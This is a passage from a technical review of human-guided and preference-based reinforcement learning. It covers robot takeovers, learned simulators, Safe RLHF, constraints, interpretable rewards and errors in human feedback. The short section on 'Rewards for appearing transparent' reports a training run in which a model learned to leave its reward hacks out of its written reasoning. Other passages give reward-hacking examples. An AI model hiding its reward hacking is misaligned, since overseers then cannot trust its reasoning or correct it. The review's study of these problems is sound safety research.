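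*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a region around the person's actions. The policy can look for better actions within this region without any penalty for departing from the person's. If it leaves the region, the critic steers it back towards an action learned from successful human experience.

Their method also allows for late reactions by lowering the value of up to ten of the agent's actions before each takeover. At ten decisions a second, this covers up to one second, although it may penalize some good actions. People can also mark a state from which the robot can no longer succeed, so the critic learns that the state leads to failure even if a takeover came too late. On five real tasks, the robots reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

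### Letting a program take over

All these methods need a person at the controls throughout training. *UniIntervene++* hands most of the takeovers to a learned agent. At intervals, this agent chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out a written plan using the cameras. The agent's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either program and for running any controller for a long time.

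Such an agent could come to rely on the helpers and never detect that the policy had improved, so it sets aside periods in which the policy has to work alone. Later periods become longer if the policy makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, and shorter if it strays or a person has to step in.

On five real tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a USB plug, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time on average, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned.

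A helper or a person was in control for 56% of the steps, so the robots did not need less help overall. Much of the human work had shifted to writing the plans. Without the planning program, success on the two tasks tested fell to zero. The demonstration-following system that had succeeded in every trial on its inventors' own tasks averaged 73.67% success here. In one run, its gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the system continued along the demonstrated path.

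The learned agent's reward also measures progress at the task, not danger, so a person still had to stop unsafe movements, mostly early in training. The 0.77% figure covers only the time people spent steering, not watching. Training the robot to move the ring took 131 minutes, and a person steered for about 24 seconds of that. They would have had to watch the whole time to catch an unsafe movement whenever it happened.

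## Judging simulated behaviour before the agent acts in the world

Someone who judges simulated behaviour can take their time, whereas someone who supervises a moving robot has to watch constantly and react quickly. A simulated crash also damages nothing, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without ever taking it in the real world. For many tasks nobody has written an accurate simulator, so several methods begin by learning one from recordings of earlier behaviour.

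### A simulator made from recordings

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) introduced the ReQueST method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A neural network learns from recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action, and chaining these predictions gives a simulator. ReQueST uses this simulator to generate short stretches of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. To act, the agent tries many action sequences in the simulator, carries out the beginning of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

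The reward model would learn little from random behaviour, so the program searches for four kinds of sequence: those the model scores very high, those it scores very low, those that several copies of the model score differently, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The high-scoring sequences help the user catch reward hacking. If the model wrongly gives driving in circles a high score, the search is likely to find that behaviour, and the user can correct the score before the agent drives a real car.

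Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task and a car-racing game, with programs in place of users. The simulators learned from random exploration, which can itself be dangerous. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people, and their simulator learned from mostly safe recordings. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total to provide the recordings. Judging the simulated clips took another ten hours. Contractors drew a curve for each clip to show how good each moment was, instead of labelling steps.

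An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell at least 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST cut the number of falls during training to between a third and a twentieth, and the contractors caused all of these while recording. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the trained agent was about as safe as before. The simulator had no examples of falling, but the contractors gave low scores to positions near the edge, which was enough to keep the agent away. On the cliff grid, this would mean marking the edge squares as bad so that the robot takes the detour.

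Some dangers come without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator's predictions carry over to porcelain ones.

In another arena, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and hardly did the task. The ReQueST agent learned from people's curves instead, and only agents trained this way managed to collect apples. But people can only give tampering a low score if they recognise it on the screen.

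### Five minutes of simulated driving

ReQueST's search for informative clips is slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute in the car-racing game. One of the best ReQueST models needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting. In their own method, DROPJ, a person produces the clips by driving:

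1. A simulator learns from 600 recorded drives of 1,000 steps each.
2. The person drives in the simulator with the arrow keys for ten half-minute runs, and deliberately visits dangerous places.
3. The program cuts these runs into 20-step clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. The car uses the simulator to compare 15 possible action sequences, each 15 steps long. It carries out the first four actions of the best one and plans again.

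The person's clips were more varied than ReQueST's. With the same kind of labels, they also led to higher returns, although the difference in returns was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### What a reason adds to a preference

A plain preference doesn't show whether the person rejected a clip because it was slow or because it was dangerous. DROPJ uses the reason to set the label mu, which is the probability of preferring the first clip that the reward model should predict. The model's own prediction, p, comes from the gap between the two clips' total rewards through the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimises

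loss = −mu × ln(p) − (1 − mu) × ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p equals mu, which happens when the gap is ln(mu / (1 − mu)).

| Person's judgement | Label | Gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | None; a larger gap always lowers the loss |
| Both safe, first one better | 0.75 | ln 3, or about 1.1 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

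A comparison between two safe clips pushes their scores apart only until the faster clip scores 1.1 more than the slower one, but a comparison between a safe clip and an unsafe one keeps pushing their scores apart however large the gap becomes. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the network must also fit other comparisons.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety over other goals. The proof shows that when the predicted probability p is 0.5, a safety label influences the prediction with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary label. This is a good reason to expect safer behaviour, but it doesn't prove that every safe drive will score higher than every unsafe one.

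Small differences in speed can add up. Suppose four clips show a car driving at slow, moderate, fast and very fast speeds, and each clip scores 1.1 more than the next slower one. If nobody has compared the slowest and fastest clips directly, the gap between them may reach 3.3. If the learned penalty for touching the grass is 3, a very fast car that cuts a corner across the grass then outscores a slow car that stays on the road.

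Labelling a pair of unsafe clips 0.5 also teaches the model to score a brief touch of the kerb the same as a long drive across the grass, so it gets little guidance on choosing the lesser harm.

### Less grass and a lower score

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the best model from each method in ten drives. The car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained with plain preferences, and it slowed down for bends, while the others sometimes ran wide or spun out. Its return was significantly lower than that of cars trained with preferences that allowed ties. Answering the 500 questions took about 66 minutes, only four minutes longer than answering the same number without reasons.

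The agent trained entirely in the simulator, so it never drove on the grass during training. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached a return of around 2,800. The game's own reward did little to discourage this, since it added 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracted only 1 for each step on the grass.

DROPJ's count of zero also excludes violations in the recordings, which had to include failures so that the simulator could predict what happens on grass. The researchers made the recordings by playing the game, mostly driving safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The 600 recorded drives contain 600,000 steps. If a twelfth of those steps were on grass, the recordings would contain as many violations as the ordinary agent's training. The method therefore prevents the most harm where recordings of accidents already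 exist, or where people can stage harmless ones, such as a car rolling gently into foam barriers.

The trained car is only as reliable as its simulator and reward model. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, it still drove fairly well, but with ten it could hardly drive. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road made little difference, but changing both seriously impaired its driving.

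In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious danger in each pair, and each danger had its own label. When the pothole label was set to 0.95, which caps the gap at about 2.9, and the grass label was left at 1, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the two labels had the opposite effect. The labels are therefore a simple way for people to choose which dangers matter most.

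However, the dangers can be linked. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the label for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. With both potholes and traffic on the road, lowering the label for ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.75 reduced collisions but made the car drive more on grass and through potholes. This is further evidence that the theorem describes a tendency. Ordinary preferences had probably contributed to safety too, since people disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had not yet hit.

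### Wrong answers about safe and unsafe clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the person's answers at random to test how much errors matter. When they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's return fell somewhat, but the car still hardly touched the grass. Both versions with plain preferences got much worse. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ stayed partly safe with up to 10% wrong answers but broke down above about 15%.

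The labels help explain the difference, because a wrong answer about two safe clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75, while a wrong answer about safety can turn a 1 into a 0. If 15% of the answers to one kind of safety question are reversed, the average label drops from 1 to 0.85, which limits the gap to ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.7. At 25%, the limit would be about 1.1, and safety would count no more than speed. This calculation assumes random mistakes, which do less harm than systematic ones.

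A second person answered the same 600 questions. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of the safety-critical ones and 23% of the others. Both skipped 172 of the 600, often because simulator glitches made the clips hard to judge. A car trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass in its ten test drives and had an average return of 2,086.

### Reasons as something to predict

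A reward model can also learn to predict people's reasons for their preferences. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's paths around obstacles, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a single network to predict both the preferred path and the reasons for it, hoping that the features it learned for predicting reasons would also improve its rewards.

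They then trained policies on the task's own reward plus a small multiple of the learned one. They also tested a penalty on large learned rewards and on sudden changes from one step to the next. This penalty needs no extra human input and addresses a known gap in the data: comparisons of whole paths give little information about how to divide the reward among individual steps. The table shows the results when the learned reward had a weight of 0.2. Three people compared paths without knowing which policy had produced them, and the last column shows how often they chose the policy's path.

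| Reward model trained on | Distance kept from obstacles | Success | Chosen by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly improved on plain preferences in the ratings, but the penalty helped at least as much. Adding reasons to the penalty slightly increased the average distance from obstacles and lowered the success rate. With a weight of 0.1, however, the combination had the highest success rate, at 78.3%, compared with 75.0% for the penalty alone. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a strong alternative, so their results give little support for collecting reasons before trying the penalty.

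The case for DROPJ's use of reasons is stronger because the reason directly changes how much a comparison counts. When Kazantzidis and colleagues raised the safety label and kept the ordinary label fixed, the car spent less time on the grass, so softer labels alone do not explain the improvement.

### A separate cost with a limit

DROPJ still combines speed and safety in one reward, so a large enough gain in one can in principle outweigh a loss in the other. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them by having the agent maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit d. The cost might be the number of collisions, or the output of a network trained on people's judgements of harm.

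The usual way to solve such a problem, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, is to maximise

reward − lambda × (cost − d)

and to adjust the multiplier lambda during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and an average of 0.3 collisions per trip, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and 0.05 collisions. The engineer sets the collision limit, d, to 0.1. With the penalty weight, lambda, at 10, driving fast scores 8 and driving slowly scores 6.5, so the robot drives fast. If the program adds 20 × (cost − d) to lambda after each round of training, lambda rises to 14 and then to 18. Driving slowly now scores 6.9 and driving fast scores 6.4, so the robot drives slowly. Lambda then falls by 1 per round until driving fast scores higher again. In the long run, the robot drives fast in one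 round out of five and averages 0.1 collisions per trip.

The engineer thus sets the accident rate directly, whereas a fixed crash penalty sets it only implicitly. But the robot exceeded the limit in the first two rounds and continues to exceed it every fifth round. The limit also applies only to the average, so individual collisions can still happen.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a language model. Paid workers compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to weigh one against the other. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% for workers who gave a single overall preference.

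A reward model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons don't provide the zero point needed to set a limit on cost, so the workers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful. The cost model was trained to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones. For example, three answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 3 average zero.

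After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In a comparison using the first round of training, none of seven fixed cost weights, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had little safety training, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly in the last round, so the limit applied to an imperfect prediction of harm.

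Later work changed how strict the limit is and when it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with a condition that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights.

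### Safety labels without a cost model

Robots pose an additional problem because they make long sequences of decisions. If a cost model underestimates the danger by 0.01 per step, the error reaches 10 over a task of 1,000 steps. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore train the policy directly on people's judgements, without first learning a reward or cost model. Their method, PRESA, uses recorded clips, preferences between them, and a safe or unsafe label for each clip.

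To use the safety labels, PRESA gives each clip a score that measures how much more likely the new policy is than a reference policy to take the actions in the clip:

score = sum over steps of gamma^t × beta × ln(new probability / reference probability)

With beta at 0.1 and no discounting, a policy that doubles the probability of every action in a 20-step clip gives the clip a score of 20 × 0.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4. Training raises the scores of safe clips and lowers those of unsafe ones, relative to the average. A similar formula incorporates the preferences, and an adjustable multiplier turns the safety part into a constraint.

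Gong and colleagues report that PRESA learned safe policies with high rewards from both synthetic and real human feedback, and outperformed methods that had access to the true rewards and costs. It also avoids the expense of collecting comparisons of how dangerous two clips are.

An agent trained this way does no damage while it learns, because it only uses existing recordings. But without a simulator, engineers can't find out how safe the policy is until they run it in the real world, a problem Rahtz and colleagues note about offline training in general. The engineers also have no separate reward or cost to inspect first.

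### Staying within the limit while learning

For agents that have to learn by acting, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement than Safe RLHF. Every policy that runs during training must meet the limits, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries to see which changes people prefer. An adjustable multiplier doesn't ensure this, as the delivery robot's first two rounds show.

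Their algorithm replaces the multiplier with a barrier. Let the margin be the distance between a policy's expected safety and the required minimum. The algorithm maximises

expected reward + eta × ln(margin)

where eta is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so the push away from the limit, eta / margin, keeps growing. With eta at 0.01, the push is 0.1 when the margin is 0.1 and 1 when the margin is 0.01.

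A large update could still cross the barrier. The algorithm therefore cautiously estimates the margin from people's answers to "is this safe?" and takes a step only as large as that estimate allows. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in training then meets the limits. In a synthetic task and a language-model task, their algorithm always kept some margin. A multiplier method repeatedly broke the limit, although it came closer to the best possible reward.

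The proof assumes that training starts from a policy already known to be safe, and that a known formula relates people's answers to the true level of safety. The limits still apply to each policy's average, so a permitted policy can occasionally do something harmful. The guarantee may also require a great deal of human work, because halving the remaining distance to the best reward multiplies the upper bound on the number of human answers by between 128 and 256.

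## Making rewards and policies easier to understand

People can spend hours comparing clips and still not know what reward a neural network has learned from their answers. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause could be a bad reward or too little training. Reward code from a language model is readable, but many tasks depend on judgements that people can't put into words or code.

### Reward models as decision trees

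Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replaced the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the car less than 1.16 units from the goal?". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a single reward value. People still only compare pairs of runs, and the program builds the tree from their answers:

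1. It gives each run a score that fits the comparisons.
2. It divides that score equally among the steps of the run.
3. It adds tests that separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, and sets the reward of each leaf to the average for the steps in it.
4. It removes tests that contribute too little accuracy.

Dividing a run's score equally among its steps, as in step 2, can mislead. Suppose a run of ten steps scores 10, with eight steps in a corridor and two at the goal. Every step gets 1 point, so the corridor looks as valuable as the goal. If people also judge a ten-step run that stays in the corridor, and it scores 0, the corridor's average drops to 8/18, or 0.44, while the goal's stays at 1. The comparisons therefore need to include runs that start well and then fail.

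Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people on four simulated tasks, about 600 per task, or roughly an hour of work. Agents trained on the resulting trees learned to balance a pole and land a spacecraft almost as well as agents whose trees came from error-free answers. They failed at a maze and a driving task, for reasons visible in the trees. In the maze, one large leaf gave the same high reward to the whole upper third of the map, so the agent earned no more reward by continuing to the food there.

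The driving tree correctly gave its highest reward for being close to the goal. Further away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal strip, and within the strip it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs people saw went straight ahead to a goal on the right. The program had treated a common feature of successful runs as the cause of their success. In one later run, the car drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it, and that run still scored in the top 10% under the learned reward.

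Reading the tree can also help during training. In another test, one person taught the spacecraft to land. The first tree rewarded any position near the ground, regardless of speed, and the craft crashed. When the person spread the same number of comparisons over a longer period of training, the new tree penalised falling too fast, and the landings became softer.

Agents may perform somewhat worse with rewards learned by trees than with rewards learned by neural networks. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared the two on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons made by a program. They measured how much worse an agent did with the learned reward than with the true one, on a scale where 100% means doing no better than acting at random. The typical loss was 4% to 12% for trees and 3% or less for networks.

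The trees had about 20 leaves. One tree, for the task of following another aircraft, had 17 leaves and gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues could trace this to 49 comparisons between runs that went below that altitude and runs that stayed just above it, all of which favoured the higher flight. The same tree had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, and the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. A reader could notice this omission only if they already knew the ideal distance.

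Some rewards are readable without being written as a tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that rewrite a reward in a simpler form, for example with fewer non-zero values. Removing a potential-based hint is one such rewrite, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Which part of the reward decided

A Q-value combines everything an agent expects to gain or lose, so you can't tell from it why one action ranks above another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits the reward into named parts and trains a separate critic for each. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total Q-value.

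Suppose a delivery robot can go round a table or squeeze past a person.

| Part of the reward | Go round | Squeeze past | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Energy | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

Going round loses 2.5 points on delivery and energy. The program searches for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this loss, and here the 3.5-point advantage on collisions is enough by itself. The explanation is therefore that the robot goes round because that route has fewer expected collisions. If the robot otherwise behaved the same, cutting the collision penalty by about 29% would reduce this advantage to 2.5 points and make the two actions equal.

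Such explanations are only correct if every part describes the same future behaviour. In an earlier method called HRA, each critic estimated future reward as if the agent would next do whatever was best for that critic's part of the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent on a grid with a treasure worth 15 and gold worth 10. When it stood directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended, collecting neither. One critic's estimate was based on taking the treasure on the next move and another's on fetching the gold, so the total for walking into the wall was higher than the 15 points for taking the treasure immediately. Their own algorithm avoids this by basing every critic's estimate on the same next action, the one with the highest total.

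They also examined an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. Near the landing site, hints about speed and distance determined its choices, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence. Potential-based hints cancel out over time, so with an exact critic they can't change which action the agent chooses. If a decomposition shows that hints determine the choice, either the hints have become part of the goal or the critic is still inaccurate.

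Reward models for language can also use concepts that people can name. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), the model scores an answer on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, then uses these scores to predict which answer people prefer. Labelling every concept for every pair of answers would be expensive, so the method selects the labels likely to be most informative.

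### Whether explanations help people find faults

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested decomposed rewards on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game and predicted each one before seeing it. Afterwards, one group saw bars showing the expected value of each part of the reward, another saw heatmaps of what the agent's network responded to, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

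At the end, people who had seen both explanations described the agent's method significantly better than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The agent also had a fault, which was that its critics predicted heavy losses from attacking its own allies even for actions that attacked enemies. This happened because it had learned with SARSA, whose estimates included the random attacks on allies it made during training. The reward bars made the fault visible, and all eight people who noticed it had seen them, but roughly seven in eight of the people who saw the bars missed it.

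The explanations helped much less with prediction. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best, apparently because a simple guess such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" happened to be right. People with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined. Retzlaff and colleagues list explanation size among the things to measure when experts evaluate an agent, and these results support measuring it.

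Showing people the agent's behaviour can make up for some of what decomposed rewards leave out. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined decomposed rewards with short videos of the agent in decisive situations. In two user studies, the decomposed rewards were more useful than the videos for working out an agent's priorities, but the videos helped further when two agents' priorities differed only slightly. Septon, Amitai and Amir point out that decomposed values don't show what would happen after the rejected action. Their method, Contrastive Highlights, shows the outcomes of the chosen and rejected actions side by side.

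### Rewards with a memory

Sometimes the right reward depends on what happened earlier. A robot that has to fetch a parcel from a shelf and take it to a desk should earn a point at the desk only if it has the parcel. A **reward machine**, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps track of the stage the task has reached:

```
stage 1:  robot reaches the shelf    -> stage 2,   reward 0
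stage 2:  robot reaches the desk     -> finished,  reward 1
stage 2:  robot drops the parcel     -> stage 1,   reward -1
```

A reader can check these three lines for reward hacking much more easily than they could check a network's weights. The only loop goes from stage 1 to stage 2 and back, and the robot loses a point each time around. If an engineer gave it 2 points for reaching the shelf, it would gain 2 − 1 = 1 point per round and could collect points forever by fetching and dropping parcels.

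Reward machines normally need something to label events such as "reaches the shelf". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces these labels with formulas about the state itself, such as x > 8 and y < 2. One version of the method also works out the formulas automatically, which gives the user a readable description of a previously hidden reward. A person still has to check that x > 8 and y < 2 correctly describes the shelf.

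### Behaving as people expect

Even a readable reward can leave a robot's behaviour hard to predict. On an open grid, a robot can reach a goal three squares up and three to the right by 20 equally short routes. A reward of −1 per move doesn't favour any of them. If a person asks the robot to make all its upward moves first, only one of these routes remains, and it earns the same total reward as the others.

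Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, built this idea into a shield. The shield first replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. It then switches to the person's preferred action if that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as the current action's. Since a trained agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, the preference mainly decides ties. It has more influence early in training, when many Q-values are still equal and the agent often acts at random.

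Twenty-six people tested the shield on a robot that moved on a grid. Each person placed the goal and some obstacles, and asked the robot to pass the obstacles clockwise or anticlockwise, or to keep to the north or south. Everyone saw the robot learn in four ways: following their preference, explaining its actions, doing both, and doing neither. The explanations compared the chosen action with the alternative, in the form "the robot chose this because if it had chosen that...".

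Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they knew what it would do next, and how far it behaved as expected. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the three ratings into a transparency score. They reported test statistics (z) but no effect sizes. Dividing z by the square root of the number of participants gives an approximate effect size, r. An r of 0.5 or more is conventionally considered large.

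| Higher score | Lower score | p | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and explanations | Explanations only | below 0.001 | 0.67 |
| Preference and explanations | Neither | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| Preference only | Explanations only | 0.030 | 0.43 |
| Preference and explanations | Preference only | 0.036 | 0.41 |

Following the preference and explaining it clearly did better than explanations alone or neither. The other two differences would not be significant after a standard correction for the six possible comparisons, which requires p below about 0.008. Following the preference without explaining it was not significantly better than doing neither, and explanations alone did not help. But participants had stated a preference in every condition, so in the explanations-only condition they heard a robot justify actions that ignored their request. Explanations might work better when people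 have not asked the robot to act differently.

People also said they would feel safer with the robot that did both. These results are all ratings, and nobody tested whether participants could predict the robot's next move or whether the robot had fewer accidents. This matters because people in the strategy-game study described the agent better without predicting it better.

Asking the robot to go north or clockwise also sped up learning by leading it to rewards sooner, while asking it to go south or anticlockwise slowed learning down. The shield stayed on after training because the learned policy might not have included the preferred actions.

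### A learner that shows its doubts

Predictability matters during training too, because people teach better when they can tell what the agent needs. Thomaz and Breazeal programmed their simulated cake-baking robot to look at the objects it was considering before it acted. The robot looked at several objects when it was uncertain and only one when it was confident. People then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it didn't need help.

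This could make several kinds of human signal more reliable, including ratings for COACH, which depend on people knowing how the agent currently behaves. Someone supervising a robot arm might also take over earlier if the robot signalled doubt before it got stuck. However, a robot can be confident and wrong, and its lack of hesitation may lead the person to relax when they need to intervene.

In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observed that most interactive methods still sent information only from the person to the robot. They suggested hesitation gestures as one way for a robot to show uncertainty. They also wanted people to be able to ask a robot about its decisions, which could reduce the time spent supervising it.

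### Decisions in terms that people can name

An explanation is easier to check if the agent bases its decision on things that people have names for. SCoBots, a 2024 design for agents that play Atari games, turn the screen into objects with positions and speeds, and then into relations such as the distance between a ball and a paddle. A decision tree chooses the action using only these concepts. In Pong, the designers could see from the concepts that an agent was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, since the two usually move together. They could correct this by removing the opponent from the agent's concepts.

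Named features can also help people check a learned reward. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings of drivers stopping for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The recordings fit at least four rewards: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, including a plastic bag. More recordings of the same kind would not show which reward is right, and a car with the wrong one may not stop for a lone dog.

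In their method, the person picks a situation, and the program reports its reward there and how much each feature contributes to it. Suppose stopping for a pedestrian with dogs is worth 10 points. One candidate reward might credit all 10 to the pedestrian, while another credits 5 to the pedestrian and 5 to the dogs. The person rejects the first explanation because it gives the dogs no credit. The program then shows explanations from other candidates, the person picks the closest one, and the program updates the reward. Preference learning uses reasons in the opposite way, with the person supplying the reason and the program learning to predict it.

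An everyday scene can thus reveal a fault that would cause harm only in rare situations. Mahmud and colleagues reported that the method learned rewards that matched people's intentions and generalised in five test environments, whereas adding demonstrations or preferences did not always improve the reward. But the person still has to choose useful situations. As with inverse reward design and the unseen lava, an explanation of a street scene will not show what reward the car assigns to something missing from both the scene and the car's list of features.

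### From a readable reward to a readable policy

A reward scores what happens, but it does not fully determine which action a policy chooses in each state. That choice also depends on how the environment responds, how long the agent has trained and, as the cliff grid showed, which algorithm it uses. The aircraft agents had a readable reward tree with 17 leaves, but they planned with neural networks that predicted how the aircraft would move. A pilot could read why a manoeuvre scored badly but might not see why the agent had expected it to go well.

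A readable policy therefore needs its own restriction. The cliff robot's edge route fits into three rules:

```
in the last column         -> down
in the starting square     -> up
anywhere else              -> right
```

These rules show that the robot never chooses "down" above the cliff and that it walks along the edge. To judge whether that is safe, the reader also needs to know about the gusts of wind.

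For larger agents, the usual approach is to train a neural network first and then fit a decision tree to its choices. Because the tree is a copy, it may differ from the network in states that matter. If the tree moved up from an edge square but the network moved right, someone reading the tree would approve a detour that the robot never takes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly as the policy. People can then read the same tree that chooses the actions, although it must stay small for anyone to follow it.

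### Rewards for appearing transparent

An agent that earns more reward when its explanations look good may learn to omit its bad behavior from them rather than stop it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a model's written reasoning also affected its training. Words linked to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

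## When people give wrong or misleading signals

When a model's reasoning omits its reward hacks, people who rate the model by reading that reasoning are also misled, and they may reward the wrong behaviour even if their ratings are careful and sincere. Human signals also go wrong in simpler ways, and a remedy for one kind of fault may not work for another.

Suppose a person compares clips of a delivery robot in a warehouse. They make a **random slip** when they occasionally press the wrong button. They make a **systematic error** if they always underestimate the robot's stopping distance and so favour clips in which it drives too fast. A **hidden fact** can mislead them if the forward-facing camera misses a shelf that the robot scrapes with its rear corner. A **misreading** occurs if they correctly choose a clip because the robot is heading the right way, but the algorithm treats the choice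 as based on the rewards within the clip.

### Why random slips do the least harm

Suppose 90% of people would prefer clip A to clip B if they answered carefully, but slips reverse 20% of all answers. The share of answers that favour A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of the ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, it would learn from careful answers. The gap is about half as large, but A still ranks above B. Slips pull every share towards 50% but cannot push it past 50% unless they reverse more than half the answers. Collecting more answers also helps, since the majority favours A 89% of the time with five answers and 99.5% of the time with 25.

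*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version. If people's errors in valuing the options are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option, then with enough data the learned scores rank the options correctly.

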